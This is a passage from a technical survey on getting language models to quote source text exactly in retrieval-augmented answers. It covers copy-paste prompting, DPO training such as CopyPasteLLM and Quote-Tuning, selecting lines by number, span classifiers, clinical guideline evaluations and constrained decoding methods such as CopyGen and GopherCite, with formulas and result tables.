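- **CP-Link** does the same but lets the model add linking sentences of up to 15 words, as well as an introduction and a conclusion.
- **CP-Refine** has one model instance write an answer and another review it for copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency. The writer revises the answer for up to five rounds, or until it reaches a target copying score.

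The check on extracted sentences is looser than the one Windisch and colleagues used. It accepts a text similarity of 95%, so a 100-character sentence could pass even if "may" had been changed to "must".

CP-Refine calculates its copying score as

copying score = 0.6 × coverage + min(density^0.25 / 4, 0.4)

Density stops adding to the score at about 6.6, so an answer can reach the target of 0.99 only if at least 98.3% of its words are copied. A wrong answer can still score higher than an accurate one. The reversed answer "Nurses who did not reported fewer medication errors" scores 0.95, while the accurate "Overall, nurses who napped during their breaks reported fewer mistakes" scores 0.88, so the reviewer has to catch such errors.

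Long and colleagues compared the schemes with two ordinary prompts on RAGTruth and two other question sets. The table gives average results for the smallest and largest of the four models they tested. Faithfulness is the mean of two support checkers' scores, and perplexity comes from GPT-2, a small, older language model.

| Prompt | Mistral 7B: faithfulness | Mistral 7B: perplexity | DeepSeek-V3: faithfulness | DeepSeek-V3: perplexity |
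|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer strictly from the passages | 77.6 | 26.8 | 71.9 | 42.6 |
| Answer and cite passages | 60.5 | 18.8 | 74.6 | 31.3 |
| CP-Order | 87.7 | 47.3 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| CP-Link | 89.3 | 52.8 | 80.5 | 32.8 |
| CP-Refine | 87.3 | 21.0 | 88.9 | 26.1 |

CP-Refine looks like the best compromise. It came within about two points of the highest faithfulness score for both models, without the high perplexity that CP-Order and CP-Link produced with Mistral. Perplexity was the only measure of fluency, though.

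CP-Link's extracted sentences were sound, but the few words the model had to write between them did a lot of harm. Another model compared the answers in pairs and judged which had fewer false connections, meaning conclusions that link unrelated parts of the passage. With both Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3, CP-Link did worst on this test for every question set. Its support scores were still higher than those of both ordinary prompts, so the support checkers apparently missed much of the harm.

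### Training on preferred answers

Prompts like these take several model calls for every question. Long and colleagues therefore used the answers they produced to train CopyPasteLLM, a family of small models that copy without special prompting. They began with 365 questions, each with a passage, and prepared the training data in four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3 writes six answers to each question, using the three copying schemes, the two ordinary prompts and a prompt without the passage.
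2. A program filters the answers by support, coverage, density, relevance to the question and perplexity.
3. A model compares the remaining answers in pairs, looking for altered facts and false connections, and ranks them.
4. If the dataset includes a correct answer, the program adds it to the end of the top-ranked copied answer and adds wrong answers to the other copied ones. The paper calls this step stamping.

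This produces about five pairs per question, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Let P₀ be the probability that the original model assigns to an answer and P the probability after some training. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training reduces

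loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a given change in probability affects the loss. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer ten times as probable and leaves the rejected one alone, the loss falls to 0.41 at β = 0.3, the setting for CopyPasteLLM. The formula has no term for copying. The model learns to copy only because the preferred answers copy more than most of the rejected ones.

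The main tests of the trained models measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions. In the hardest ones, a passage contradicts well-known facts, and the answer scored as correct is the one the passage gives. FaithEval contains science questions of this kind. ConFiQA uses facts from Wikidata, a public database, and in its multi-conflict set every step of the reasoning relies on an altered fact.

| Base model | FaithEval: prompt only (%) | FaithEval: best rival (%) | FaithEval: CopyPasteLLM (%) | ConFiQA multi-conflict: prompt only (%) | ConFiQA multi-conflict: CopyPasteLLM (%) |
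|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67.1 | 80.2 | 92.8 | 37.3 | 86.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.6 | 77.1 | 89.3 | 39.0 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | 68.1 | 92.6 | 15.5 | 83.5 |

These gains are large for 365 training questions, but the comparison on FaithEval is not quite even, because 241 of those questions came from FaithEval, though not from the part used for testing. Context-DPO, the closest competitor for the first two models, was trained on 18,000 examples from ConFiQA instead. For Llama 3.1 8B, where the lead is largest, the comparison included no other trained model. The ConFiQA results are more convincing, because CopyPasteLLM was not trained on any ConFiQA data. With Mistral 7B, it even beat Context-DPO on the multi-conflict set, by 82.5% to 80.4%.

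CopyPasteLLM also raised average accuracy from 90.3% to 95.7% when the passages were accurate. On biomedical questions the gain depended on how clear the evidence was, because copying helps little when no sentence in the passage settles the question. Llama 3 8B improved from 75.5% to 86.9% on questions where human experts had readily agreed on the answer, but only from 48.9% to 51.3% where they had first disagreed. Llama 3.1 8B got slightly worse on these disputed questions.

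### Does copying cause the improvement?

The pattern in RAGTruth is weak evidence that copying prevents errors, because the dataset compares only six models, which differ in much more than how often they copy. In question answering, Niu and colleagues counted 0.06 marked spans per hundred words for GPT-4, and 0.59, 0.48 and 0.40 for the Llama 2 models, from smallest to largest. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) attributes the differences in this dataset to the models' general ability. A more capable model may both copy more and make fewer mistakes, without one causing the other.

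The annotation rules also account for part of the correlation. Annotators marked anything an answer added to the passages, even if it was true, and additions were much more common than contradictions. Copied words add nothing to the passages, so more copying leaves less text that annotators could mark as an addition.

Comparing sentences instead of models gives stronger evidence. Using the human labels in RAGTruth, Pham and colleagues found that 12.2% of authored sentences were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. But models may copy mainly when the passage has a ready-made answer, and those questions are easier. The best experimental evidence still comes from Dreyer and colleagues, who varied how much a single summarization model copied and found that errors increased as copying fell.

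Training a model to support its answers better can also make it copy more. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had better support but both answers contained about the same amount of copying. The copied share of the model's answers still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%. This is one reason they developed a training method that gives no credit for copied sentences.

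To find what caused CopyPasteLLM's results, Long and colleagues left out parts of its training recipe. A model trained without any answers from the copying schemes did consistently worse on ConFiQA than the full version, which suggests that copied examples help. But the recipe adds wrong final answers only to copied candidates. If the rest of the recipe stayed the same, removing those candidates also removed the pairs that contrast a right final answer with a wrong one.

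Without the stamping step, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model, even though the preferred answers still contained plenty of copied text. Much of the gain in accuracy therefore comes from teaching the model to commit to the passage's answer, which copied reasoning alone does not achieve.

Simply copying more of the passage doesn't make answers more accurate either. CoCoLex, which steers each word choice towards the passage, reached a median copy coverage of 98.9% with Llama 3 8B, but only 17.9% of its FaithEval responses contained the expected answer. With an ordinary prompt, coverage was 55.2% and 34.2% of responses contained the expected answer. With CopyPasteLLM, the figures were 84.4% and 37.2%. CopyPasteLLM was much better than CoCoLex at copying the relevant part of the passage.

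### When the passage is wrong

A score of 92.8% on FaithEval means the model gave the false answer 92.8% of the time. This counts as success because the benchmark tests whether a model follows its source.

Whether that is desirable depends on why the passage and the model disagree. If a hospital has changed its guidelines since the model's training, the model should follow the passage. If the passage contains a typo or planted misinformation, following it could do harm. FaithEval's altered passages do not test whether a model can tell these cases apart. The 47.5% score of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, may reflect good knowledge of science as much as poor reading. Long and colleagues warn that a copying model may reproduce biased or incorrect sources.

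A reader may need to know what a document claims even when the claim is false, so ignoring the source is no solution. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim. One version agreed with what models generally accept and the other contradicted it. They asked 22 model versions for summaries and counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. Every model was less faithful to the contradicting version, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and summarized 66.7% of the contradicting documents faithfully.

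DPO made this problem worse. In Tulu 3 70B, an openly documented model, the gap grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points after DPO. On safety-related topics, the share of summaries that reversed the source's claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference data had marked faithful summaries of harmful claims as rejected. That would fit with CopyPasteLLM, where DPO had the opposite effect because the preferred answers followed the passage.

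When a source makes a false claim, reporting it faithfully with a separate warning is better for readers than silently correcting it or repeating it without comment. The reader sees the source's words and knows to check them. The accuracy test for CopyPasteLLM cannot measure whether the model does this, because the model has to answer with a single letter.

### Quoting from training data

Quote-Tuning, which Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) present in *Verifiable by Design*, also uses DPO to encourage copying, but it gives the model no passage to copy from. It trains the model to reproduce Wikipedia text memorized during pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. The researchers argue that a program can confirm a quote from a trusted collection almost instantly, while any claim in the model's own words needs checking.

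They measure quotation with the QUIP score (Quoted Information Precision). For a text x and a trusted collection C,

QUIP(x) = (number of 25-character sequences in x that occur in C) / (number of 25-character sequences in x)

The 25-character sequences overlap, so a text of 100 characters contains 76 of them. If the whole text is in Wikipedia, its score is 100%. Changing one character in the middle breaks 25 sequences and lowers the score to 51/76, or 67%. But even a common phrase such as "one of the most important", which is exactly 25 characters long, counts as a quote wherever it appears. The score also does not distinguish many short quotes from a few long ones, although a long quote is more useful to someone checking an answer.

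To create the training pairs, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and a program computes their QUIP scores. The program then picks two responses of similar length and marks the one with the higher score as preferred, so no person has to label anything.

In the open-ended test, Llama 2 7B read the first 32 tokens of a Wikipedia passage and continued it for 128 tokens.

| Method | QUIP (%) | ROUGE-L (%) | BARTScore | Perplexity |
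|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.7 | 21.8 | −4.95 | 9.03 |
| Ordinary training on Wikipedia passages | 29.1 | 21.9 | −4.90 | 9.58 |
| Best of 32 attempts by QUIP | 47.9 | 23.8 | −4.95 | 6.63 |
| Quote-Tuning | 59.2 | 23.1 | −5.02 | 5.39 |

Quote-Tuning more than doubled the QUIP score. Adequacy, meaning how well a continuation matches the real one, stayed about the same, since one of its two measures (ROUGE-L and BARTScore) rose slightly and the other fell slightly. BARTScore uses another language model's log-probabilities, and values closer to zero are better. Perplexity, which Zhang, Marone and colleagues use to measure fluency, fell from 9.03 to 5.39. They attribute this to Wikipedia's careful editing. The model that calculated perplexity had probably been trained on much of Wikipedia, which may also explain part of the drop.

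Training also increased quoting when the model answered questions. On real Google queries, it raised the QUIP score of the chat version of Llama 2 7B from 34.9% to 54.5%, while an instruction to use only information attributable to Wikipedia raised it to just 36.2%. Asking for quotes works well when the text is in the prompt but does little when the model has to recall it from memory.

When asked who had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards, the original model named LeBron James, while the tuned model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. Scores on four tests of general ability fell by less than two points each.

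The QUIP check shows that a string occurs somewhere in Wikipedia, but it does not identify the article or test whether the article is about the same subject as the answer, so a reader still has to find the source of each quote.

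## Selecting source text by number instead of regenerating it

Instead of asking a model to type out a quote and then checking it, a developer can ask only where the quote is and have ordinary software fetch the text. The method is easiest to follow on a short document, such as this invented hospital guideline, which a program has split into numbered lines:

1. Nurses on night shifts may nap during a break.
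2. Before a nap, hand over all patients to a colleague.
3. Do not nap if either of these applies:
4. You are the only nurse on the ward.
5. One of your patients needs checks every 15 minutes.
6. Limit naps to 30 minutes.
7. After waking, wait 15 minutes before preparing medication.
8. Nurses can book the quiet room at reception.

Suppose a nurse asks, "May I nap on my break tonight?" The program sends the model the question and the numbered guideline, with an instruction to return only the numbers of the relevant lines. The model returns "1, 3-5". The program checks that every number is between 1 and 8, looks up those lines in its stored copy, and displays them.

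The reader sees only lines copied from the guideline, so the model cannot change "may" to "should". If the program always shows lines in their original order, the guideline's eight lines can form 2⁸ = 256 different answers, including an empty one. If the model can also choose the order, they can form 109,601.

Many of those answers would still be bad. If the model writes "12", the lookup fails and the program can ask again, but if it writes "8" instead of "3", the program displays an irrelevant line. If it writes only "1", a nurse who is alone on the ward sees permission to nap without the rule against it. Order matters too, because the output "3, 8, 4, 5" would put the quiet room among the reasons not to nap.

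A program can prevent that last error by sorting the lines, but sorting doesn't help when the lines come from several documents. The CP-Order scheme in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* therefore makes ordering a separate task, in which the model receives sentences with identifiers and returns only the identifiers in a sensible order. The model has already generated the sentences before this step, so CP-Order protects their wording only during ordering.

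Models sometimes change text when they retype it. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) used a language model to extract factual statements from criminal court opinions. The model occasionally altered special characters and uncommon legal terms, so the researchers added a program that matched its output to the original text. Current models rarely misquote, as the cancer-trial test by Windisch and colleagues showed, but looking up the text by number rules out such errors, so there is no need to check for them.

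### Fetched quotes with commentary

*Deterministic Quoting*, a post by Yeung, describes a system built at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices. The system combines fetched quotes with commentary that the model writes. Willison (2024), a software developer, linked to the post on his blog in May.

The program splits documents into chunks of about a paragraph and gives each a unique title. It prompts the model to summarize the answer in plain English and to quote whole chunks with their titles. When the model finishes, the program keeps the titles but replaces the quotes the model typed with the stored text. If a title doesn't match any chunk, the program treats the quotation as invalid. The reader sees the stored text on a blue background and the model's commentary on white.

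Yeung compared this system with an ordinary RAG system that used ChatGPT 4:

| Measure (60 test cases) | Ordinary RAG (%) | Deterministic quoting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content in the commentary | 12 | 2 |
| Relevant quote or data | 90 | 92 |
| Question answered | 83 | 88 |

With 60 cases, relevance differs by about one case and questions answered by about three. The drop in invented content is larger, from roughly seven cases to one, but the test set is not public and Yeung calls the results preliminary. No invented text appeared on the blue background, as the design guarantees. Yeung also reports that users understood the difference between the two backgrounds intuitively, but gives no measurements.

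Commercial systems use a similar lookup. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes a feature of its Claude models in which software splits documents into sentences and the model attaches references to its claims. The software then turns each reference into the cited text and its location. Developers don't pay for the cited text as model output, because the model doesn't generate it. Anthropic has guaranteed that the references point to real places in the documents. But the model writes the claims in its own words, so a valid reference can accompany a claim that the cited sentence doesn't support.

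### Marking spans with a classifier

A system can also select text without asking a language model for numbers. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes using VerbatimRAG to answer questions about hospital records. VerbatimRAG can select text with a classifier, a small model that labels each sentence as relevant or irrelevant. A language model then writes a template for the answer, and a program fills it with the selected sentences.

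The template can introduce an error even when every inserted sentence is exact. One template begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and lists three sentences from a patient's record. One of them says the patient's wound is healing well, which cannot be a reason for the operation. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that templates may introduce inaccuracies. The competition they entered also limited answers to 75 words, so a model often had to shorten the filled template, and the answer was then no longer verbatim. The current software package, *verbatim rag*, stores templates for common types of question, so a person could check each one before anyone uses it.

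*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) applied the system to more than 114,000 research papers on language processing. Its classifier has 150 million parameters, far fewer than most language models. It reads a question and a chunk of a paper and estimates the probability that each token belongs to the evidence. The program marks tokens with a probability above 0.2, joins marked spans no more than 20 characters apart, and drops spans shorter than 10 characters. Qwen 3.6 35B, a language model, labelled the examples used to train the classifier, about 21,000 in all.

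For the test, the researchers marked the relevant spans in 100 pairs of questions and chunks. Precision is the share of the selected words that they had also marked, and recall is the share of their marked words that the system selected. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same measures work for lines. If answering the nurse's question requires lines 1, 3, 4 and 5 and a model selects 1, 3 and 8, precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.57.

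| Extractor | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-Verbatim classifier | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small, ordinary prompt | 40.4 | 56.0 | 46.9 |
| Mistral Small, prompt for longer passages | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, prompt for longer passages | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |

The classifier had the best F1, higher even than that of the model that labelled its training data, mainly because it selected less irrelevant text. Of the 100 chunks, 53 contained no evidence. The classifier selected nothing from 60 chunks, while Mistral with the prompt for longer passages selected nothing from only 35. But the classifier also missed more than half of the words the researchers marked.

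The comparison covers only 20 different questions. Recski and colleagues also chose the cut-off by comparing scores on the same 100 pairs, which may inflate the classifier's results. They did not measure how well annotators agreed, and the task is hard even for experts. For one question about parsing algorithms, the annotations keep a single 92-character sentence from one 4,700-character chunk but 76% of another chunk.

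In *Evaluating Extraction-Based RAG*, Kunerth (2026) tested VerbatimRAG on questions that need long answers. Its answers were more faithful and concise than those of a strong generative system, which writes in its own words, but less complete and cohesive. When the systems had to find the passages themselves, VerbatimRAG did slightly worse than the strongest generative system because it could not make up for a failed search.

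### Line numbers compared with copied sentences

Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, compared line selection with other ways of extracting answers from three sets of British clinical guidelines:

| | University College London Hospital (UCLH) | Somerset NHS Trust | NICE, the national guideline body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Acute care | Mostly cancer care | Long-form national guidance |
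| Questions | 96 | 50 | 500 |
| Mean guideline length (words) | 746 | 3,153 | 5,224 |
| Source of reference answers | Guideline lines chosen by experts | Clinicians' own words | GPT-4o-mini, with human review |

Every strategy except a baseline search begins with a model choosing one guideline. The system then extracts the answer in one of four ways:

- **COPY** asks the model to type out the relevant lines word for word and to prefer the minimum that fully answers the question.
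- **LINES** asks for line numbers, and a program fetches the text.
- **JuniorDoc** has one model instance draft an answer from memory. Another then copies the guideline sentences that support, correct or add to the draft.
- **Safety** asks for the smallest set of complete sentences that answers the question. The model labels each sentence as an answer, a required detail or safety-critical information.

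The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on the UCLH questions. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b. Its F1 values are averages of the scores for individual questions, so they can't be calculated exactly from the other columns.

| Strategy | Mean answer length (words) | Word precision (%) | Word recall (%) | Word F1 (%) |
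|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 45 | 78.8 | 82.8 | 76.7 |
| LINES | 109 | 53.8 | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| JuniorDoc | 118 | 42.1 | 87.5 | 50.9 |
| Safety | 45 | 73.7 | 80.1 | 71.7 |

LINES recovered the most reference text. The Qwen model showed the same pattern, with recall of 90.4% for LINES and 80.5% for COPY. Ive and colleagues conclude that line selection is the best strategy for short guidelines, because omissions can be dangerous. However, COPY had better precision and F1, and its answers were less than half as long.

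The prompts also gave LINES an advantage in recall. The LINES prompt includes instructions to select the maximum number of relevant lines and to include a line when unsure, while the COPY prompt calls for the minimum. A model following these instructions would select more text for LINES even if both strategies used line numbers. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 11-point gain in recall comes from the numbers.

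Regardless of this comparison, using line numbers guarantees the wording because the text is looked up. The model also needs only a few more digits to select a longer passage, whereas COPY has to generate every extra word. A fair test of recall would give both strategies the same instruction about how much to select.

Drafting an answer first often worked better on longer guidelines. With the full Somerset guidelines, JuniorDoc recovered 63.9% of the reference words, compared with 56.9% for LINES and 52.7% for COPY. With three other models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B) on NICE guidelines, JuniorDoc recovered 95% to 97% of the medical terms in the reference answers, and LINES recovered 85% to 94%. Ive and colleagues suggest that the draft helps the model find evidence in a long text. LINES answers could also be very long, averaging 441 words with GPT-5-mini, compared with 28 for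 the reference answers.

In another test, a search first narrowed each NICE guideline to about 835 words. LINES then recovered 72% to 73% of the medical terms, more than any other strategy but well below its results with the full guidelines. The search had probably removed some of the relevant lines before the model could select them.

### Omission, the typical error of selection

A system that displays only source text can still leave out something the reader needs. Three clinicians from the SafeLLM team looked for such omissions in gpt-oss-120b's answers to the 96 UCLH questions. They compared the answers with the original guidelines and did not see the reference answers.

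| Clinicians' verdict on completeness | LINES (answers) | Safety (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 60 | 49 |
| Minor omission | 8 | 18 |
| Major omission | 0 | 16 |
| Minor addition | 22 | 12 |
| Major addition | 6 | 1 |

Safety left out important information in one answer out of six, even though its labels emphasize safety. For example, its answer about treating pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, included the main drugs but omitted a medicine to protect the stomach and the follow-up with a cardiologist. The likely cause is the instruction to select the smallest set of sentences. COPY had a similar instruction, and its answers were about as long as Safety's and scored only slightly higher on recall. The clinicians did not rate COPY, so it is unclear whether it made as many major omissions.

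LINES had no major omissions, but with only 96 answers the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Its errors were mostly additions. When asked who should see a patient with pancreatitis, it gave the right contacts and then added sections on imaging and ongoing care. A doctor can skip extra material, but someone who doesn't know the guideline can't notice a missing line. The verdicts are somewhat subjective, since all three clinicians agreed on completeness for only 6 of the 12 questions they shared, though most disagreements were between neighbouring categories.

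Omissions were more common in ArchEHR-QA 2026, a competition on answering patients' questions from hospital records. In one task, systems picked the numbered sentences that an answer needed, and organizers scored the choices against expert labels. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which ran GPT-4.1 five times and kept each sentence that at least three runs had selected. Its F1 was 63.7%, with a precision of 60.2% and a recall of 67.6%, so it missed about a third of the essential sentences. Another team had a higher recall, 75.7%, but a lower precision, 52.3%.

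Precision rises to 77.8% if sentences labelled "supplementary" also count as correct, so many of the winner's extra sentences were useful. The sentences it missed are a more serious problem. If a system finds each essential sentence with a probability of 67.6%, independently of the others, it finds all of them 46% of the time when an answer needs two and 31% when it needs three. In practice the chances are not independent, but answers that need more sentences are still more likely to be incomplete.

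Drafting an answer first may help here too. Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, had a model write several candidate answers and then mark as essential only the sentences needed to support those answers. They argue that this is easier than judging relevance in the abstract. Their system came third in the same task, with an F1 of 62.9%. Recall was 82% on the 20 development cases but only 67% on the 47 test cases, so a system that seems complete on a few familiar records may miss much more on new ones.

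### Tables, broken lines and inferences

Selection by number works best when each numbered unit makes sense alone. Table cells often don't, because an entry such as "30 mg" means little without its row and column headings. The SafeLLM evaluation left out common tables and flowcharts, which made at least one answer incomplete. Its list of conditions for discharging a patient with a kidney stone lacked the stone's size and location, which were in a separate table. When a table was relevant in ACL-Verbatim, annotators marked only its caption, so a system that matched their labels perfectly would display the caption without the numbers. If a scanned page has no text layer, the software has nothing to number, and Anthropic's feature cannot cite it.

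Splitting ordinary text into units can also cause errors. The SafeLLM guidelines came from PDF files, and lines in the NICE set average about six words, so a 20-word sentence may take up three or four lines. If the model misses one, the reader may see a recommendation without its "unless" clause. Larger units avoid most of these breaks but bring in more irrelevant text. Yeung chose paragraph-sized chunks with boundaries that would make sense to a reader, and found preparing them tedious. Anthropic lets developers define their own units for lists and transcripts. For the nap guideline, a developer could store lines 3 to 5 as one unit, so that neither condition could appear without the prohibition.

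The identifiers must also be unique. Yeung notes that several documents may contain a section called "Introduction" and that a collection may hold several revisions of the same document. If two revisions share an identifier, the lookup could return the exact wording of a rule the hospital has since changed.

Some questions have answers that no single line states. A nurse who wakes at 3:05 might ask whether she can prepare medication at 3:10. The system can display line 7, "After waking, wait 15 minutes before preparing medication", but she has to work out that the answer is no. Patient records raise harder questions, such as whether a treatment worked, when the evidence is spread across several days of test results. Arvan and colleagues instruct their model not to cite a sentence for a conclusion that no single sentence states. A developer can leave such conclusions to the reader or let the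 model state them in commentary, as Yeung does, but the lookup doesn't prevent errors in the commentary.

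## Restricting word-by-word generation to text in the source

A program that looks up text by number can only display whole units, such as lines or sentences. To quote a few words within its own sentence, a model has to generate them token by token, and it can get any of them wrong. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a rule. For quotations, the rule is that the quoted words must form a verbatim span of a source passage.

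### Why free copying fails

*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested exact copying on four tasks. Models had to extract clauses from contracts into a structured format, quote evidence from biomedical papers, explain a piece of code and then reproduce it, and copy long random keys. An output counted as correct only if all of it matched the target, apart from blank lines and some spacing. Three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters got 51.9% of the outputs right on average.

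Most errors took one of two forms. A model can replace a token inside a span with a similar one. While copying a random key, one model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" but copied everything around it correctly. A model can also copy past the end of a span. For example, if someone asks for the rule "Limit naps to 30 minutes" from the invented hospital guideline, the model might also copy the next line, about preparing medication.

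Both errors occur when the model is nearly undecided. Before it computes probabilities, a model gives every token a score, called a logit. For the next token in the source,

margin = logit of the source token − highest logit of any other token

This study used greedy decoding, so the model copied the token if the margin was positive. Correctly copied tokens usually had large margins. Drift typically occurred where the margin was slightly negative, and overruns where it was slightly positive even though the span had ended. The two errors therefore need opposite corrections. A rule that simply favours source text would prevent some drift but cause more overruns.

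### When to copy, how far and when to stop

The method that Zhang, Gao and colleagues propose, CopyGen, leaves the model unchanged and adds three small networks, one for each decision:

1. **When to copy.** A program finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the output that also occurs in the source. If the run has at least five tokens, a network decides whether to start copying. The model has to produce those first tokens unaided.
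2. **How far to copy.** Another network estimates how many more tokens to take. If the run occurs in several places in the source, the program can try the continuation from each.
3. **When to stop.** The original model scores the proposed tokens, and the last network adds a correction of between −8 and +8 to each margin. The program accepts tokens until it reaches a corrected margin of zero or less.

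Suppose the program proposes four tokens with margins of 6.0, −0.2, 5.1 and 0.3, and the corrections are 0, 0.9, 0 and −1.1. The corrected margins are 6.0, 0.7, 5.1 and −0.8, so the program accepts the first three tokens. The corrections keep the second token, where the model would have drifted, and drop the fourth, which would have run past the end.

The table gives the share of exactly correct outputs, averaged over the three models. Fine-tuning here means further training on 658 to 2,250 examples of each task.

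| Task | Original model (%) | With CopyGen (%) | Fine-tuned model (%) | Fine-tuned, with CopyGen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7 | 23.6 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| Biomedical papers | 62.3 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| Code | 76.9 | 82.7 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| Random keys | 54.5 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 95.7 |
| Average | 51.9 | 70.3 | 91.3 | 95.2 |

CopyGen raised the average for the original models by 18.4 percentage points, a relative gain of just over 35%. For the fine-tuned models, the gain was 3.9 points, or about 4%, and nearly all of it came from the random keys. On the three realistic tasks, CopyGen added only 0.4 points to the fine-tuned models' results.

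The contract results also suggest that many failures had little to do with copying. Fine-tuning raised the score from 13.7% to 95.0%, probably because the models learned which clauses to return and in what format. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, copied 99.2% of the random keys exactly but got only 56.0% of the contract outputs right. A model that can copy a long random key can copy a clause, so most of its contract errors were probably in where a clause begins and ends or how to format it.

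Simpler rules helped little or not at all. A mask that allowed only continuations found in the source averaged 51.6%, slightly below ordinary generation. It scored zero on contracts, where the output had to wrap each clause in formatting that the source didn't contain. For one model, Qwen3-8B, adding 1 to every margin raised the average on the realistic tasks from 58.0% to 59.5%, while the learned corrections raised it to 72.9%. But those corrections depend on suitable training data. When trained only on papers and code, CopyGen did not improve Qwen3-8B's accuracy on contracts.

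CopyGen makes exact copying more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The model can misquote the first few tokens of a span, before copying can start, and it can return to free writing at any point. A guarantee requires a rule that the model cannot override.

### From soft copying to a fixed rule

Earlier models could copy, but no rule made them do so. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, built a summarization model called a pointer-generator network, which mixes two sources of words at each step. One is its ordinary vocabulary. The other is the source text, where the model assigns each word an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a word w is

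P(w) = g × V(w) + (1 − g) × A(w)

where g is the model's current preference for its vocabulary over copying, V(w) is the probability of w in the vocabulary, and A(w) is the total attention on w wherever it occurs in the source. Suppose the source says that a valve must be "closed", and g is 0.4. If V is 0.1 and A is 0.7 for "closed", its probability is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46. If V is 0.3 and A is 0 for "opened", its probability is 0.12. Copying makes the correct word much more likely, but the wrong one is still possible.

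See and colleagues give the example of a news article about Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidency and planned to fight corruption. A model without copying could not produce his name because it was not in the model's vocabulary, and it wrote that his administration would "destabilize nigeria's economy". The pointer-generator network got the name right but wrote that he planned to fight corruption "in the northeast part of nigeria", whereas the article had connected the northeast with violence. See and colleagues call this summary accurate, although it joins the beginning of one statement to the end of another. This can happen because the network copies or generates each word separately, with no mechanism to keep a copied phrase intact.

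Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, introduced a fixed rule. Their system, GopherCite, used a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters to answer questions from pages found by Google Search. Each answer consisted of a claim, the title of a page and a quote, with special markers around each part. A program followed the markers and changed the rule accordingly:

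- In the claim, the model could use any token.
- In the title, it could only spell out the title of a page it had received.
- In the quote, it could only continue a stretch of text from the pages, begin another stretch or end the quote.

A quote could leave words out because the model could begin another stretch of the source text. The examples in one of the prompts marked these gaps with an ellipsis.

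The researchers adopted the rule because examples in a prompt had not reliably produced exact quotes, especially long ones. After a short round of fine-tuning, the model's quotes were exact about 75% of the time without the rule. A later stage of training also penalized inexact quotes, because the program that enforced the rule was an unfinished prototype.

Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote was enough to show it was true. The best version of GopherCite met both standards on 80.0% of 115 factual questions people typed into Google. Reference answers with evidence chosen by people met them on 83.5%. On 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, GopherCite's best result was 66.9%.

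The rule alone achieved much less. On the Reddit questions, an untrained version that followed examples in its prompt and could only quote exactly met both standards 20.7% of the time. Another untrained version wrote the answer without a quote, and a program then picked the sentences from the page most similar to the answer. This version met both standards 42.1% of the time, though it had somewhat of an advantage because it also chose among several attempts. Still, the model could quote a page exactly and pick the wrong part of it.

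Training on human preferences did more to improve the choice of quotes. On the Google questions, the fine-tuned model's first attempt met both standards 50.4% of the time. When a second model, trained to predict raters' preferences, picked the best of 64 attempts, the figure rose to 80.0%. An answer supported by a well-chosen quote could still be false. DeepMind's announcement, *GopherCite* (2022), describes the system answering "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoting the company's slogan as evidence.

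### Brackets as a switch

GopherCite kept the claim and the quote separate. *SEMQA* (2023) combines them in answers that mix free text with quoted spans from several sources, and provides human-written examples. A language model writing in this format marks quotes with brackets, but it generates the quoted words like any other text and may misquote.

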